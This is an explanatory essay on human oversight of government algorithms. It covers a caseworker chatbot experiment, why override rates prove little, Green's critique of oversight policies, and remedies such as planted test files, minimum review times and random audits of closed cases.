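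### A chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Language models give advice in sentences instead of scores, and a confidently worded paragraph about benefit rules can be hard to check. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how such advice affected 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications.

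Between May and July 2025, 125 participants each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared both correct and incorrect suggestions so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

| Suggestions shown | Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
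|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped on average, but its wrong suggestions did considerable harm. On easy questions, where the control group did best, a wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct answers by two-thirds. If 75 of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly on their own, only about 25 would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion.

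Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered 65% correctly, compared with 22% in the control group, but they could have got every question right by agreeing each time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Telling staff to be more sceptical may therefore not fix review, because they may catch more errors but also reject even more correct answers. Staff need a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, such as the policy manual, which they could not consult in the experiment.

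The sample was small, with only 17 people in the medium-quality group, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept those who failed in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. The results for those who passed were in the same direction.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the average improvement at 40%, which matches the experiment's rise from 49% to 70% as a proportion of the starting figure. It also describes a 14-week pilot with the actual chatbot, in which use tended to decline over time. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that newer staff gained most. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, which developed the chatbot. Newer staff may well gain most from correct suggestions, but they are probably also the least able to recognise wrong ones.

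### Why a 5% override rate proves little

Agencies rarely know which recommendations were wrong, so they tend to count how often officials disagree with the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found European guidance that treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Spain's police leave about 95% of VioGén scores unchanged, which would look suspicious by that standard, but the rate alone cannot show whether they correct the scores that are wrong.

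Suppose a tool makes 2,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 95% of them are right, so 100 are wrong. Officials override 5%, which is also 100.

| How officials choose what to override | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find every error | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| They are right half the time | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| They choose at random | 5 | 95 | 90.5% |

The override rate is 5% in every row. Perfect reviewers remove all the errors, while random ones almost double them, from 100 to 190. More generally, if a is the tool's accuracy, r the override rate and p the share of overrides that are right, then

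final accuracy = a + r(2p − 1).

Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. This is harder with a more accurate tool, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find among the correct results.

The formula counts every mistake equally, which is a poor assumption for closures. In the random check of Kent's tool, police solved three of the 428 cases that it would have screened out. A supervisor who reopened 20 of those cases and solved one would have been wrong 19 times, but would have solved one of the three cases that the tool would have missed. The value of reopening them depends on what else the detectives could have done with the time.

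A high override rate is not reassuring either. American judges often override a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence that these overrides have increased detention and that judges were harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

It is more useful to compare how often officials override right and wrong recommendations. Allegheny's staff closed 34% of all cases marked "mandatory" and 43% of those marked by mistake. The gap is evidence that staff could partly tell right labels from wrong ones. But De-Arteaga and colleagues could calculate the gap only because they knew which labels were wrong.

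### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they share two flaws.

People cannot reliably check an algorithm's recommendations in the way policies require. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

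The second flaw is that requiring human oversight makes a bad tool look safe. Green's example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consider a defendant's risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change some, the court was relying on judges to correct a tool whose accuracy it doubted.

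Human oversight also shifts blame from those who choose a system to the employee who uses it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective made a bad decision, but he had not chosen the system. If a Michigan caseworker had signed each fraud finding, the agency could have blamed her, even though she would have had to apply the same rules.

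Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why it needs it, with evidence that its planned form of review works. The public would then have to approve the proposal. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. He does not want to remove reviewers and leave the software in charge.

### How far the replies succeed

The Allegheny study is the best evidence against Green's first claim, because trained staff corrected serious errors in real cases. He cites it but gives it less weight than the many studies in which people did badly. He describes the general pattern fairly, but the conclusion that people cannot correct such errors is too strong, since some did. An agency that cites Allegheny in its own defence should still have to show that its staff have similar access to the facts.

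*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, accepts that oversight often fails but argues that it can work and that regulators should require proof. In its authors' experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that situation. This is close to the first stage of Green's own proposal, but he adds public approval, which may do little for burglary victims, who seldom know that they have a stake in it.

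A different reply is that reviewers do more than catch bad predictions. Australia's job seekers, for example, need an official to consider whether cancelling a benefit is too harsh, which she can do even if she predicts missed appointments no better than the software. Green agrees that such decisions need human judgment, so he would have people make them and use algorithms only where research shows a benefit. His answer is persuasive where an agency has enough staff, but in an understaffed agency someone still has to choose which cases get a person's attention.

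### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who must record her own view before seeing the software's recommendation cannot simply adopt that recommendation. Green considers this requirement one of the more promising ideas, and some experiments have found that it improves the decisions people make with software. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer would have done without the tool.

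Doing this takes time, which the agency bought the software to save. As a compromise, the agency could do it for only a sample of cases. The sergeant in the burglary example has 480 minutes for 60 reports. If she judged six of them without the recommendation and spent 20 minutes on each, she would have 360 minutes for the other 54, or just under seven minutes each instead of eight. After 50 shifts, her force would have 300 independent judgments to compare with the software's. It would still need to investigate the cases where the two disagreed to learn which was right.

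### Planted errors and minimum review times

A manager can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by adding files whose recommendations are known to be wrong to the reviewer's queue. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray displays. Gosciak and colleagues used the same principle when they wrote wrong suggestions for the chatbot.

Old solved cases would make good test files for a police force. The 26 cases that Kent police had solved but the formula scored below its threshold are realistic mistakes, and a reviewer who spots an absurd planted error may still miss ordinary ones. If a sergeant kept 20 out of 50 such files open, her catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. The force would also have to count how many hopeless cases she kept open, because keeping every case open would give her a catch rate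 of 100%.

Test files must not affect a real person. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically have created the fault in Allegheny's tool on purpose, because children's safety was at stake. Managers should tell staff about the tests and use the results to improve the screen or the workload before criticising individuals. Otherwise, reviewers may protect themselves by overriding too many recommendations.

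A minimum review time would prevent officials from closing cases in seconds, and it would take less staff time than it sounds. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.8 million offences that police forces in England and Wales closed in a year without a suspect would take 300,000 hours, or about 180 full-time staff, four for each force. But a timer can only keep a file open, and a reviewer might do something else until it runs out. Extra time also achieves little if the reviewer sees only the answers that the software used.

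Agencies could instead change which choice takes more effort. Allegheny's staff needed approval to close a high-risk case, whereas the sergeant has to write a justification to keep one open. If her system required one sentence on why nothing in the officer's notes was worth following up, she would have to look at the notes before closing the case.

### Investigating closed cases at random

Fully investigating a random sample of closed cases, as Kent did, tests the decisions against what detectives can find, whereas every other remedy depends on someone's opinion of a file. If the force draws the sample after reviewers have confirmed the closures, it will learn what both the software and the reviewers missed. The detectives should not know the scores, since they might try less hard on a case predicted to fail.

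The sample has to be large because solvable cases are rare among closures. Suppose a force closes 50,000 cases a year, investigates 500 of them at random and solves five. Its best estimate is that it closes 500 solvable cases a year, but the true number could plausibly be from about 160 to 1,160. Repeating the exercise each year would narrow the range. But the 495 unsuccessful investigations would take up detectives' time while other victims waited.

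Benefit agencies can do it far more cheaply, since checking a debt or a fraud finding takes paperwork rather than detectives. They also need to check fewer cases when a system is failing badly. Michigan's agency let its automated fraud system run for 22 months. If 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, a careful check of 20 random ones in the first month would probably have found 18 or 19 with no fraud.
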